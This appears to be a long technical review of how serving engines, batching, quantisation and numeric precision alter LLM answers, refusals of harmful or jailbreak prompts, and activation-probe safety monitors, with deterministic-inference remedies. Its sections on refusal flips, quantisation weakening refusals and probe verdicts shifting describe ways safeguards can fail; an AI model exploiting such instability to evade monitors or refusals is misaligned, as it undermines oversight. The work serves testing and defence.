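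| Engine | GSM8K accuracy as configured | Without the added start marker | Without the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | – | – |
| vLLM | 78.32% | – | – |
| SGLang | 78.24% | – | – |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | – | – |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% | – |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% |

Without Ollama, the spread falls from 16.6 points to 4.9, and nearly all of the remaining spread comes from LMDeploy's start marker. With the marker removed, the reference and the other four engines are within about 0.2 points of each other. Numerical differences between those engines therefore had almost no effect on average accuracy for this model and test. They might have had a larger effect in BF16, which rounds more coarsely.

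The 16.6-point difference still matters to anyone who tests a model on the reference library and serves it with Ollama's defaults. An evaluator would find the cause by comparing the exact tokens and decoding settings that the two engines used. More runs would not have revealed it, since Ollama's score for this model stayed close to 62% when Pape and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.7.

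The engine's effect also varied between models. On Ollama, removing the start marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 8.3 points, and removing the repetition penalty raised it by 1.7. The engine barely affected Qwen3 4B's score on GSM8K. The model's prompt format doesn't use a start marker, and removing the penalty left its score unchanged.

Correcting the defaults still leaves numerical drift from the features that make engines fast. These include prefix caching and CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the engine can replay with less delay. When Pape and colleagues switched these features off one at a time, accuracy on GSM8K usually changed by less than half a point. On the much smaller GPQA Diamond set, disabling Ollama's prefix cache raised the distilled model's score by 3.5 points, and making LMDeploy break ties in the same way as the reference lowered it by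 3.5 points, a net change of seven questions in each case.

The direction of the drift varied between models and tests. The researchers found no single layer that caused it and no engine that was best overall. The reference library had the best average rank, but it ranked first alone in only 7 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. This variation is much closer to noise than the effect of a hidden start marker is.

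The ranking of the five models also held up well, matching the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA Diamond, where the distilled Qwen model led Qwen3 4B by one question (35.86% to 35.35%). On the reference, Qwen3 4B led by five questions. Large differences between models survived a change of engine, so the result is reassuring for anyone choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but less so for a developer claiming an improvement of half a point.

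Readers of published results often can't check which inference engine the researchers used. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines and screened more than 35,000 conference papers from 2023 to 2025. They used a language model to help identify 9,018 papers whose authors had run open models themselves, and checked a random sample of its classifications by hand. Of the 2,257 papers without a link to code, 36% named the engine. Of the 6,098 that linked directly to a GitHub repository, about 63% provided a file describing the software environment. These files may omit version numbers, so the share of papers with a fully reproducible setup is probably lower.

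### Attention kernels, caches and number formats

The same engine can produce different text if it computes attention with a different library of kernels. Attention is the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, and engines can often use any of several libraries for it. Verma ran Qwen3-8B in vLLM on 256 GSM8K problems, first with the FlashAttention library and then with FlashInfer. The text changed on 55% of the problems, compared with less than 1% when Verma repeated the run with the same library. In tests with a shorter limit on answer length, switching libraries changed 39% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 43% from Mistral-7B.

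Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer. The difference is about six problems in a single sample, too few to show that one library produces better answers. It is still a reason to check a software upgrade made between the test and the release, since an upgrade may change the attention library even when the model stays the same.

Prefix caching reuses computation from earlier requests, so a model's answers can also depend on what the server has already processed. A freshly started test server has nothing to reuse. Verma compared vLLM with the cache on and off, using five separate groups of 200 GSM8K problems and three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. The wording changed in between 34% and 47% of answers. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model, and no model got consistently worse.

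Changing the number format can alter even more answers. Operators may run one copy of a model in BF16 and another in FP16 because of different defaults, even on identical chips. In Du and colleagues' tests, switching between these formats changed between 49% and 100% of answers, depending on the model and task. For TinyLlama, 59% of answers changed on mathematics, and 64% and 70% on two coding tests. When the researchers ran both copies in FP32, all the answers matched.

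The figures in these studies come from models of 12 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tests used only 100 to 256 prompts. They are good evidence that identical weights often produce different text, but not a reliable estimate of how often this happens in the much larger models behind commercial services.

### How a stable average can hide changed answers

A model's answers can change without changing its benchmark score. The new wording may reach the same conclusion, or one wrong conclusion may replace another. Even when scores on individual questions change, gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

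Readers can follow the same GSM8K problems through these steps in Verma's cache comparison and one of Du and colleagues' tests. The column for changed scores totals the answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Change in configuration | Model | Text changed | Score changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache off to on | Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 2.9% | −0.1 points |
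| Prefix cache off to on | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 4.9% | +0.9 points |
| Prefix cache off to on | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 2.2% | 0.0 points |
| BF16 to FP16 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 82% | 19% | +1 point |

In the last row, Qwen2.5-3B got 27 of 100 problems right in BF16 and 28 in FP16. Although the totals differ by only one, the change in precision affected whether it solved 19 of the problems. It solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16.

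The cancellation gets better as the test gets larger. Suppose a share *b* of answers goes from right to wrong and a share *c* from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by *c* − *b*, but the share of users who would see a different result is *b* + *c*. If each change is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, then on a test of *n* questions the standard deviation of the change in accuracy is

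√((*b* + *c*) / *n*)

If 19% of scores change, the average typically shifts by about 4.4 percentage points on a test of 100 questions and 0.4 on a test of 10,000. A larger test therefore gives a steadier average, even though 19% of the individual scores still change. The steadier average is enough for judging how good the model is overall, but it is misleading if the evaluator wants to know whether the live service will handle a particular prompt as the test did.

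A high rate of changed text can also make the problem look worse than it is. On the coding test HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in both formats for only 26% of the tasks, but when Du and colleagues ran the programs, 98% of the tasks had the same outcome in both.

The 19% is probably also higher than it would be for a model in normal use. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B bare prompts without the chat format it expects, and it solved only about a quarter of the problems. Llama-3.2-3B, which had its proper chat format, solved 66% of the problems and switched between right and wrong on only 2% of them. That is close to the 1.3% to 2.8% that Kübler and colleagues found when they changed the engine and GPUs for a larger Llama model. The cache comparison gave 2% to 5%.

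For short answers from a model that is reasonably good at the task, it may be a fair guess that a few scores in a hundred change. For long reasoning answers, the share could be much higher. Yuan and colleagues found that nearly all such answers diverged in BF16, but they reported average scores and did not count how many answers went from right to wrong.

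## Whether refusals and safety monitors change with serving conditions

Most measurements of serving differences use mathematics or coding problems, where a program can check the final answer. Refusals are harder to study because they rarely change, and because a person or program has to judge from free text whether the model refused. The experiments so far suggest that batching alone changes very few refusals, while quantisation and the choice of serving engine can change many more. Most of these experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

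### A paired test with controls

Refusal rates, like accuracy, can stay steady while individual answers change, so testers need a paired test here too. The test changes only the serving configuration and counts label flips, which are changes in how an answer is scored, such as from refusal to compliance.

Let *b* be the number of flips towards refusal and *c* the number towards compliance. McNemar's statistic, which Kübler and colleagues adapted for measuring accuracy, is

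(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the configuration has no net effect, each flip is like a fair coin toss. The difference *b* − *c* would then average zero, with a variance of *b* + *c*, and the squared difference divided by this variance would average 1 and exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When there are few flips, testers calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead.

Because flips in opposite directions cancel in this statistic, testers should also report *c* itself for harmful requests.

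To check whether refusals change more easily than other answers, Kadadekar also runs ordinary questions under the same two conditions as capability controls. The safety prompts cover harmful instructions, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) and questions that test for social bias. The controls cover general knowledge, science reasoning and common misconceptions. Scoring errors may make the safety labels look less stable than they are, because a program can check a multiple-choice letter more reliably than it can recognise a refusal.

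In Kadadekar's largest study, 159 labels flipped towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. The test statistic is (159 − 81)² / (159 + 81) = 6,084 / 240, or about 25. If the 240 flips were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. This might suggest that batching makes models more cautious.

That conclusion has much less support than the number implies, because the counts combine results from 15 models and several batch sizes, so the same prompt can contribute more than one flip. If every unstable prompt flipped at all five batch sizes above one, the 240 flips would come from only 48 prompts, and the statistic would fall to about 5. The models also differed greatly in how often their labels flipped, so a few unstable ones could have supplied most of the total, in which case the result would describe those models rather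 than batching in general.

Pooling results across models can also hide a real effect when the models move in opposite directions. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions. Across all three, 138 labels flipped towards harmful content and 112 away from it, which gives an unremarkable statistic of 2.7. But for Qwen2.5-3B alone, the split was 68 to 33, with a statistic of 12. The other two models together had slightly more flips away from harmful content, which diluted the pooled result.

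### From a first signal to a rate of 0.16%

Kadadekar's paper (May 2026) combines four studies, and the later ones considerably weaken the first one's apparent finding. He began with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and 31,410 scored answers, using greedy decoding. An automated scorer found that safety labels flipped in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. A smaller repeat, on prompts he selected as more likely to flip, gave 1.68% and 0.42%. Refusals seemed about four times as likely to flip as ordinary answers.

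In most of these runs, he sent a group of requests at the same time and let the engine arrange them into batches. The flips could in principle have come from this scheduling rather than the batching itself, so he also gave the engine a list of prompts to process together. Safety labels flipped in 0.80% of these cases, and the results agreed with those from the first method 99.4% of the time.

Scoring errors were the larger problem. After Kadadekar corrected for differences in how the answers encoded certain characters, 26 flips went in the unsafe direction and 18 in the safe direction. That split shows no clear trend either way (McNemar's statistic is 1.5). A manual review of 63 candidate flips found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the rest were reworded refusals and other scoring errors.

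From this review, Kadadekar estimates a corrected rate of about 0.16%. The estimate is approximate, since multiplying 0.51% by 17/63 gives 0.14%. Both figures are close to the 0.14% he found for capability labels before any correction. Much of the original gap between the safety and capability rates may therefore have come from the scorer's errors on refusals.

In the extension to 15 models, refusals were again no more fragile than other answers. Across 127,224 records, safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. Flip rates varied much more between models than between the two kinds of prompt. For safety labels, they ranged from zero in the most stable model to 2.39% in the least stable. Kadadekar sorted the models into four categories by type of alignment, but the categories' average flip rates differed by at most 0.28 percentage points.

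How often batching changed a model's text at all was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91 to its rate of safety flips. Part of this correlation is built in, because a label can't flip unless the text changes. The measure is still useful, since a tester can count changed texts without judging any refusals and then examine the unstable models more closely.

Automated pattern matching supplied the labels in this extension, without the manual review that had removed most of the flips in the first study. If scoring errors were as common here, only about 65 of the 240 flips were real, which is another reason not to read much into the statistic of 25. Kadadekar concludes only that the direction depends on which models the tester includes, not that batching makes models safer.

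### Whether other users' requests matter

Kadadekar's third study tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch affects safety labels. He ran vLLM with continuous batching at a fixed batch size of eight, used five mixes of these other requests, and collected 14,250 records. He found no overall effect.

The test could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected flip rate from the first study. Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the intended requests had shared a batch. So the result is good evidence against a large effect from other users' requests, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

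Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 were in the unsafe direction (McNemar statistic of about 20). But 31 is a small total, added up over three mixes of neighbours, and the same unstable prompts may have flipped in more than one mix. The paper describes the scoring as pattern matching in one place and as a language model's judgement in another, so it is unclear how many of the 31 a manual review would confirm. In the 15-model extension, flips towards refusal outnumbered flips away from it by two to one. Kadadekar recommends watching for this pattern in larger tests, but does not think it justifies routing users' requests according to their content.

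### Removing the flips with a different kernel

The fourth study tested whether batch-dependent arithmetic had caused the flips. Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose scores had changed in the first study and ran them on one NVIDIA H100 machine, first with vLLM's standard kernels and then with its batch-invariant kernels.

| Kernels | Prompts | Label flips | Changed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 22 | 25 |
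| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The model, prompts and machine were the same, so this is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused these 22 flips, all of which were on safety prompts. However, the other 33 prompts did not flip again even with standard kernels, and only 15 of the 22 flipped in the same direction as in the first study. Some of the first study's flips may have depended on its hardware and software, and others may have been scoring errors.

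Kadadekar chose these prompts for their instability, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often refusals change. He also acknowledges limits in all four studies. He is the only author, and the rate of 0.16% rests on a single reviewer's judgements. The models were small, and he used greedy decoding, whereas live services usually sample their answers. The experiments can't show whether a larger model would have fewer requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance, or would respond differently to batching.

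### How many prompts a tester needs

The formula for missing a rare fault also gives the number of prompts, *n*, needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. If flips are independent and occur at a rate *p*, the tester needs

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

At a rate of 0.16%, *n* is about 1,870. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions, has 520 prompts, which would give only a 57% chance of seeing a flip. If half the flips are towards compliance, a tester needs about 3,740 prompts to see one of those. The least stable model in Kadadekar's extension had an uncorrected rate of 2.39%, and at that rate about 124 prompts would be enough to see a flip in either direction.

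Showing that flips tend to go in one direction takes more data. Even if every flip went the same way, the exact version of McNemar's test would need six flips to reach the usual 5% threshold. At a flip rate of 0.16%, a tester would need about 3,750 prompts to expect six. Adding reworded versions of the same request would help less than this calculation implies, because they are likely to flip together.

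The 0.16% is a rate on test prompts, many of which Kadadekar took from collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The rate over all traffic to a live service should be much lower, because most users ask for nothing that the model might refuse. Multiplying 0.16% by the service's daily requests would therefore be a mistake.

Someone who wants dangerous help can choose requests near the boundary and send them many times, but variation from batching probably adds little to their chances of success. A service that samples its answers already gives them a new chance with each attempt, whatever the batch size. Kaya found that sampling changed more labels than 4-bit quantisation did, and 4-bit quantisation changed far more than batching did in Kadadekar's experiments.

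### Serving engines and jailbreaks

Changing the engine can have a larger effect. Pape and colleagues tested two models on JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak prompts, using the same five engines and reference library as in their accuracy tests. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of successful attacks varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted the attacks.

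On vLLM, about 52% of the attacks succeeded against the distilled Qwen model and 2% against Llama. A model that refuses almost every attack by a wide margin has few answers that a small change could reverse. An evaluator who finds a success rate near 50% has more reason to repeat the test on the engine that will serve the model.

It is unclear how much of the 8.9-point difference came from rounding. Ollama's default settings caused most of the same model's loss of accuracy in mathematics and might also affect how it responds to jailbreaks, but Pape and colleagues traced the causes only on mathematics and science questions. If the defaults are responsible here too, matching the prompt and decoding settings would remove much of the difference.

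### Quantisation can change many more refusals

People who run models on phones and laptops usually use 4-bit versions, often made by a third party, rather than the version the developer evaluated. Kadadekar's companion paper, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, includes 11 models quantised with AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In seven of them, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers held up. The largest fall was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B.

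The quantisation method matters as well as the number of bits. Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format that uses roughly 4 to 5 bits per weight, never changed the refusal rate, as scored by a language model, by more than 3 points. So a tester who knows only that a model is "4-bit" can't tell which of these results to expect.

Other researchers have found smaller effects, and some of the disagreement comes from scoring. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on the AdvBench prompts. They first counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases near the start of each answer. This method missed refusals that used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, and refusals that came after a long introduction. After fixing these errors, they found that NF4,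 a 4-bit format, reduced refusals by 4.7 points.

They then used human labels on a sample of answers to correct the estimate further. Refusals fell by 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6. The rest of the fall in refusals came from answers that neither refused nor gave harmful help, which are common in very small models. The correction assumes that the automated labels are equally reliable before and after quantisation. If their reliability differs by a few points, the estimated rise in harmful compliance could disappear or double, and the human sample was too small to rule out such a difference.

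*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar drop in refusals of harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B refused 30.7% of these requests, down from 37.3%, although its accuracy on medical questions had held up best among the five models tested. But at 16 bits, the five models' refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, so an operator's choice of model could affect refusals far more than the choice of precision.

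### Why the direction depends on the particular version

Quantisation can make a model less compliant. In Kaya's experiments, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at 16 bits, but only 34.8% at 4 bits. Of the 67 labels that flipped, 54 changed from compliance to refusal and 13 changed the other way. McNemar's statistic is 25, almost the same as for Kadadekar's 240 pooled flips, but Kaya's result is much better evidence because it comes from one model and counts each prompt once. Kaya had also predicted the direction of the change from an earlier set of prompts.

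The 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it seems to have become more sensitive to that style rather than simply safer.

Qwen2.5-3B shifted in the opposite direction on a different test. Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue, which measures how easily a model abandons a refusal once an answer has begun. The 4-bit version continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. It showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts, where the model began its own answers. A tester who used only one of these tests would have missed one of the two shifts.

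Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would have done the same. Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among nearby weights in one set of altered models and added random noise of the same size in another. These altered models shifted in both directions, with an average close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the estimated shift in both models, and doubling the errors made it larger. The shift therefore depended on the particular pattern of errors in each quantised version, not just on their size.

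This helps to explain why audits disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar found that a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate on harmful requests 21 points lower than the original's. Kaya's GPTQ version of the same model complied with jailbreaks at a rate about 5 points lower than the original's. The two used different prompts and built their versions with different software, so both measurements could be right, but an operator could not use either to predict how a third version would behave.

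A developer can deliberately build a model that behaves well at one precision or on one platform and badly on another, which is another reason to test the version users will get.

### Flips that a steady refusal rate conceals

Small changes in numerical precision can alter many individual refusal decisions while leaving the overall refusal rate almost unchanged. In the test where Kaya supplied the start of the answer, 8-bit versions changed the labels of between 3% and 10% of requests, with no clear change in the overall rate. Supplying a compliant start puts many answers close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

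*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives an example in which individual refusals changed while the overall refusal rate stayed almost the same. The KV cache stores an engine's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and an operator can save memory by storing them in fewer bits. Mixtral-8x7B refused 37.5% of 320 harmful requests with a 16-bit cache and 38.4% with a 4-bit cache. However, with the 4-bit cache it complied with 19 of the 120 requests it had refused before (15.8%), and refused 22 that it had complied with. A safety report that gave only the two refusal rates would show a slight improvement and miss the 19 new failures.

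Quantisation can also make refusals more sensitive to batching. Abbas and colleagues tested LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that rounds the values passing through the model as well as its weights. They ran the 520 AdvBench prompts twice with greedy decoding, in batches of eight, shuffling them between runs so that each prompt shared a batch with different prompts.

| Model | Labels changed by shuffling at FP16 | Labels changed by shuffling at 8 bits |
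|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1 | 35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 | 50 |

At 8 bits, SmolLM2-1.7B refused 15 requests only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled order, so its overall refusal rate hardly changed. The 35 flips are 6.7% of the prompts, about 40 times Kadadekar's corrected rate. Abbas and colleagues used their keyword scorer here, so some of the flips are probably scoring errors, but the same scorer found only one flip at FP16.

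They used multiple-choice questions to look for the cause. Keeping activations at 16 bits removed the extra sensitivity, and NF4, which quantises only the weights, didn't have it. Rounding activations to 8 bits probably enlarges the tiny differences that a new batch produces. An evaluator who tests an LLM.int8() model one request at a time could therefore miss many more flips than one who tests the same model at FP16.

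### Monitors that read a model's internal values

A live service may have safeguards besides the model's own refusals, such as activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the values inside the model as it processes text. An operator might train a probe to recognise deception or misuse, and running it adds little computation because the model produces those values anyway. If a different batch size or numerical precision changes those values, a probe that worked in testing could give different results in deployment.

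*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) tested how batch size and numerical precision affect probes on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes on activations computed at a batch size of 4, then tested them at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in FP32, BF16 and FP16. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. These tasks are easier than most safety monitoring, but their correct answers are known.

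Some probes read the model's state at the end of the prompt, and others read it after the model had generated 5, 10 or 20 tokens. The table shows how often a probe's verdict on the same example changed between two configurations, and separates the examples by whether the model generated the same tokens in both.

| Where the probe reads | All examples | Same generated tokens | Different generated tokens |
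|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Numerical differences alone almost never changed a verdict. Most changes happened because the probe was applied to different text that the model had written. When only the batch size changed and the model ran in FP32, the generated tokens always matched at the positions checked, and none of the 201,960 verdicts changed.

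The model's output tokens were much less stable than the probe's classifications. In BF16, changing the batch size altered 2.1% of first tokens but only 0.14% of probe classifications at the end of the prompt. A probe has only two classes, and its score usually clearly favours one of them, so near-ties are rarer than among tokens.

Average accuracy again did not reflect most of the changes. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by 0.31 percentage points, but 2.76% of verdicts changed. These changes split almost evenly, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other, so an operator could expect about as many new false alarms as new missed cases. That may be acceptable for a spam filter but less so for a monitor meant to catch rare and serious misuse.

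Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these, because operators usually set them to raise very few false alarms and the cases are harder to tell apart. The batch sizes were also small for a live service. As a remedy, Khatri suggests using batch-invariant kernels, or running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe. The second option would remove only the small share of changes that occur when the text is the same.

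Some changes in a monitor's verdict are correct. In Khatri's tasks, the right answer depended on the original message, so whenever two verdicts differed, one was wrong. But a misuse monitor judges what the model wrote, so its verdict should change if a different batch leads the model to write something harmful. Testers can check this by generating answers at the live service's batch sizes and running the monitor on those, because stored answers from a serialised test may not include the harmful one.

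## Making the test and the live computation identical

If a live service computed every answer exactly as the test did, evaluators wouldn't need to estimate how many refusals or monitor verdicts change with load. Batch-invariant kernels can achieve this on a single kind of hardware, and Kadadekar's 22 label flips disappeared when he switched to them. But they slow the service, so researchers have looked for methods that are faster or work across different chips.

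### Fixing the order of addition

In a language model, normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention all add up long lists of numbers. Thinking Machines Lab explains how to make each operation batch-invariant. The kernel can add the numbers in any order, as long as it uses the same order for a given token at every batch size.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token. In a common version called RMSNorm, each number *x*(*i*) becomes

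*w*(*i*) · *x*(*i*) / √(mean of all the *x*²)

where *w*(*i*) is a weight from training. Calculating the mean requires a sum over the whole list. The simplest kernel gives each token to one of the GPU's processors, which does the entire sum. In a large batch, each processor handles several tokens in turn, and the order within each sum stays the same. In a small batch some processors would be idle, so a fast kernel splits one token's sum between several of them and then combines the subtotals, which changes the order. A batch-invariant kernel can simply leave those processors idle. This usually costs little, because small batches are quick to process anyway.

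Matrix multiplication has the same problem on a larger scale. Each number in the result is a long sum of products, and a kernel computes the result in rectangular tiles, one per processor. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, in tiles of 128 by 128, occupies only 64 of the 114 processors on the H100 cards used in one of the experiments below. Fast kernels therefore split the sums when there are too few tiles, and may also use different chip instructions for small batches. The batch-invariant solution is to use one tile size and one instruction for every batch.

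Attention is the hardest of the three because its sums run over earlier tokens as well as over the numbers representing each token. The order of addition can therefore depend on how the engine has divided up the text, even when it is handling only one request. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the engine has stored results for 80 tokens and is processing 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the stored and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs four. The engine can avoid this difference by putting the new results into the same store before the attention kernel runs, so that the layout is always the same.

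During decode, each request adds only one new token, but that token may have to attend to thousands of earlier ones. Computing the sum over those tokens in one piece would be slow and leave most of the chip idle, so the kernel has to split it. A typical kernel chooses the number of pieces based on how many processors are free. It might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when the service is quiet, and into fewer pieces when it is busy. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

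The engine's scheduler has to keep to these boundaries too. In an example from LMSYS, two 6,000-token prompts are waiting, and the engine can process up to 8,192 tokens at once. It would normally fill the remaining space with the first 2,192 tokens of the second prompt. If the attention kernel works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, this cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second piece, and the position of the cut depends on the length of someone else's prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode stops at the 2,048 boundary and leaves the rest for the next step.

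### A thousand answers to one prompt

Horace He gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. Thinking Machines Lab reports that standard kernels produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. Both are correct, and the post doesn't say whether any of the later differences were errors. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

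This model is much larger than those in most studies of numerical differences, so the result is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to small models. But the result comes from only one prompt, and it can't show how often a different answer would be worse.

He measured the slowdown separately, with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard version. He had not put much effort into optimising the kernels.

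### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both engines now offer a deterministic mode, but neither uses it by default. vLLM's mode is still a beta feature in late 2026, according to its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*. An earlier version of the page said the mode required recent NVIDIA data-centre chips from the H or B series, but it now also runs on older NVIDIA chips and on some from AMD and Intel. The developers have tested it on models ranging from a few hundred million parameters to DeepSeek-V3, a very large mixture-of-experts model.

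Running one model across several GPUs complicates this further, because the GPUs have to add their partial results together. Swapping two partial results doesn't change their sum, but with three or more, the order of addition can. At its launch in September 2025, SGLang's mode therefore guaranteed identical results only on one or two GPUs. vLLM now fixes the order between GPUs, except for some unusual model dimensions that none of its tested models have.

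LMSYS checked SGLang's deterministic mode by running Qwen3-8B 50 times under varying batch conditions. In one test, which mixed prompts with a long shared beginning, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt. The deterministic mode produced one output in every test. On an NVIDIA H200, the deterministic mode took 24% to 46% longer with the two faster attention libraries, and 34% longer on average. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

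LMSYS measured these timings with prefix caching switched off. According to SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, the deterministic mode now supports prefix caching with several attention libraries, but not with FlashInfer. An operator who uses FlashInfer and relies heavily on caching could therefore lose more speed than LMSYS measured.

The slowdown also grows when a server is busy. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured SGLang with Llama-3.1-8B on H100 chips. At 12 requests per second, the deterministic mode increased the median time to complete a request from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests per second, it increased the median from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, probably because requests were arriving faster than the slower kernels could process them.

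Better engineering may reduce these slowdowns. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, its matrix multiplication kernel lost about 20% of its speed compared with NVIDIA's standard library, but Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss for the group's kernel on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the matrix and how well the kernel suits the chip. *Detent* (2026) proposes keeping several batch-invariant kernels and having the engine choose among them without using information about the current batch. It claims "near-stock speed" in its title. If that holds across models and hardware, the slowdown will be a much weaker reason not to serve users this way.

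### Checking tokens after generating them

Gond and colleagues avoid most of the slowdown by using the ordinary fast kernels and then checking the result. Their method depends on token flips being rare. They generated answers to 350 requests with Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then at a load of six requests per second. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but after that the two answers quickly diverged.

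Their system, LLM-42, processes a request in the following way:

1. It processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other prompts, so the first token is always the same.
2. It generates a group of further tokens at full speed, in whatever batch the server is running.
3. It runs the model again over that group in a single pass of fixed size. Because the size never changes, the kernels always add in the same order.
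4. It keeps the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it uses the token from the second pass and discards the ones after it.
5. It replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the second pass, so that small errors from the fast kernels can't affect later tokens.

The second pass is relatively fast because the model can process the whole group in parallel. Larger groups make the pass more efficient, but a mismatch then wastes more work. In one test, the system had to recompute 7% of tokens with groups of 32 and 46% with groups of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small groups from several requests together.

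LLM-42 also lets users request determinism for individual prompts. When one of 11 running requests had to be deterministic, it generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for ordinary SGLang. SGLang's deterministic mode generated 415, because it has to use the slower kernels for the whole batch.

This would help an evaluator who needs repeatable answers from a busy server, but users who don't request determinism would still receive unchecked tokens, so their answers might not match the test. To make the test represent everyone's answers, an operator would have to check every request, which takes more computation. With every request checked, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads where all the requests were available at the start, and 6% slower in the other.

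The prototype also briefly pauses all requests on the server during each check, and it can't reuse stored work between prompts or combine its method with ordinary speculative decoding. The researchers measured speed on only one model, but they also checked that the method gave consistent answers on larger models, with up to 30 billion parameters.

### Making the arithmetic more precise

Another approach lets the order of addition vary but makes the rounding errors too small to matter. Unlike batch-invariant kernels and LLM-42, it can work across different chips.

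LayerCast, the method from Yuan and colleagues, stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before using them, so all the computation happens in FP32. This uses 34% less memory than storing everything in FP32. Yuan and colleagues tested it on two types of NVIDIA GPU with different batch sizes, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations.

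The main drawback is lower speed. Yuan and colleagues say that full FP32 takes about twice as long as BF16, but Zhu and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown. With LayerCast in FP32, Qwen3-14B took 13.1 times as long per token on an H100 and 4.4 times as long on AMD's MI300X. Modern AI chips have special circuits for 16-bit multiplication, and full FP32 can't use them. On the H100, these circuits are 14.8 times faster than ordinary FP32 arithmetic. FP32 also doubles the size of the KV cache, which leaves less memory for other users' requests.

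Zhu and colleagues designed HEAL to get most of the benefit of FP32 while still using the fast circuits. For matrix multiplication, it splits each input number into two 16-bit parts, one holding the main value and the other most of the remainder:

*x* ≈ *x*(high) + *x*(low) / 2¹⁰

The chip multiplies each part separately and adds the results. For attention, HEAL stores the intermediate results as 16-bit integers with a shared scale. A floating-point number uses some of its bits for the exponent, which is wasteful when the values cover a narrow range. Integers can use those bits for precision instead, without making the KV cache larger.

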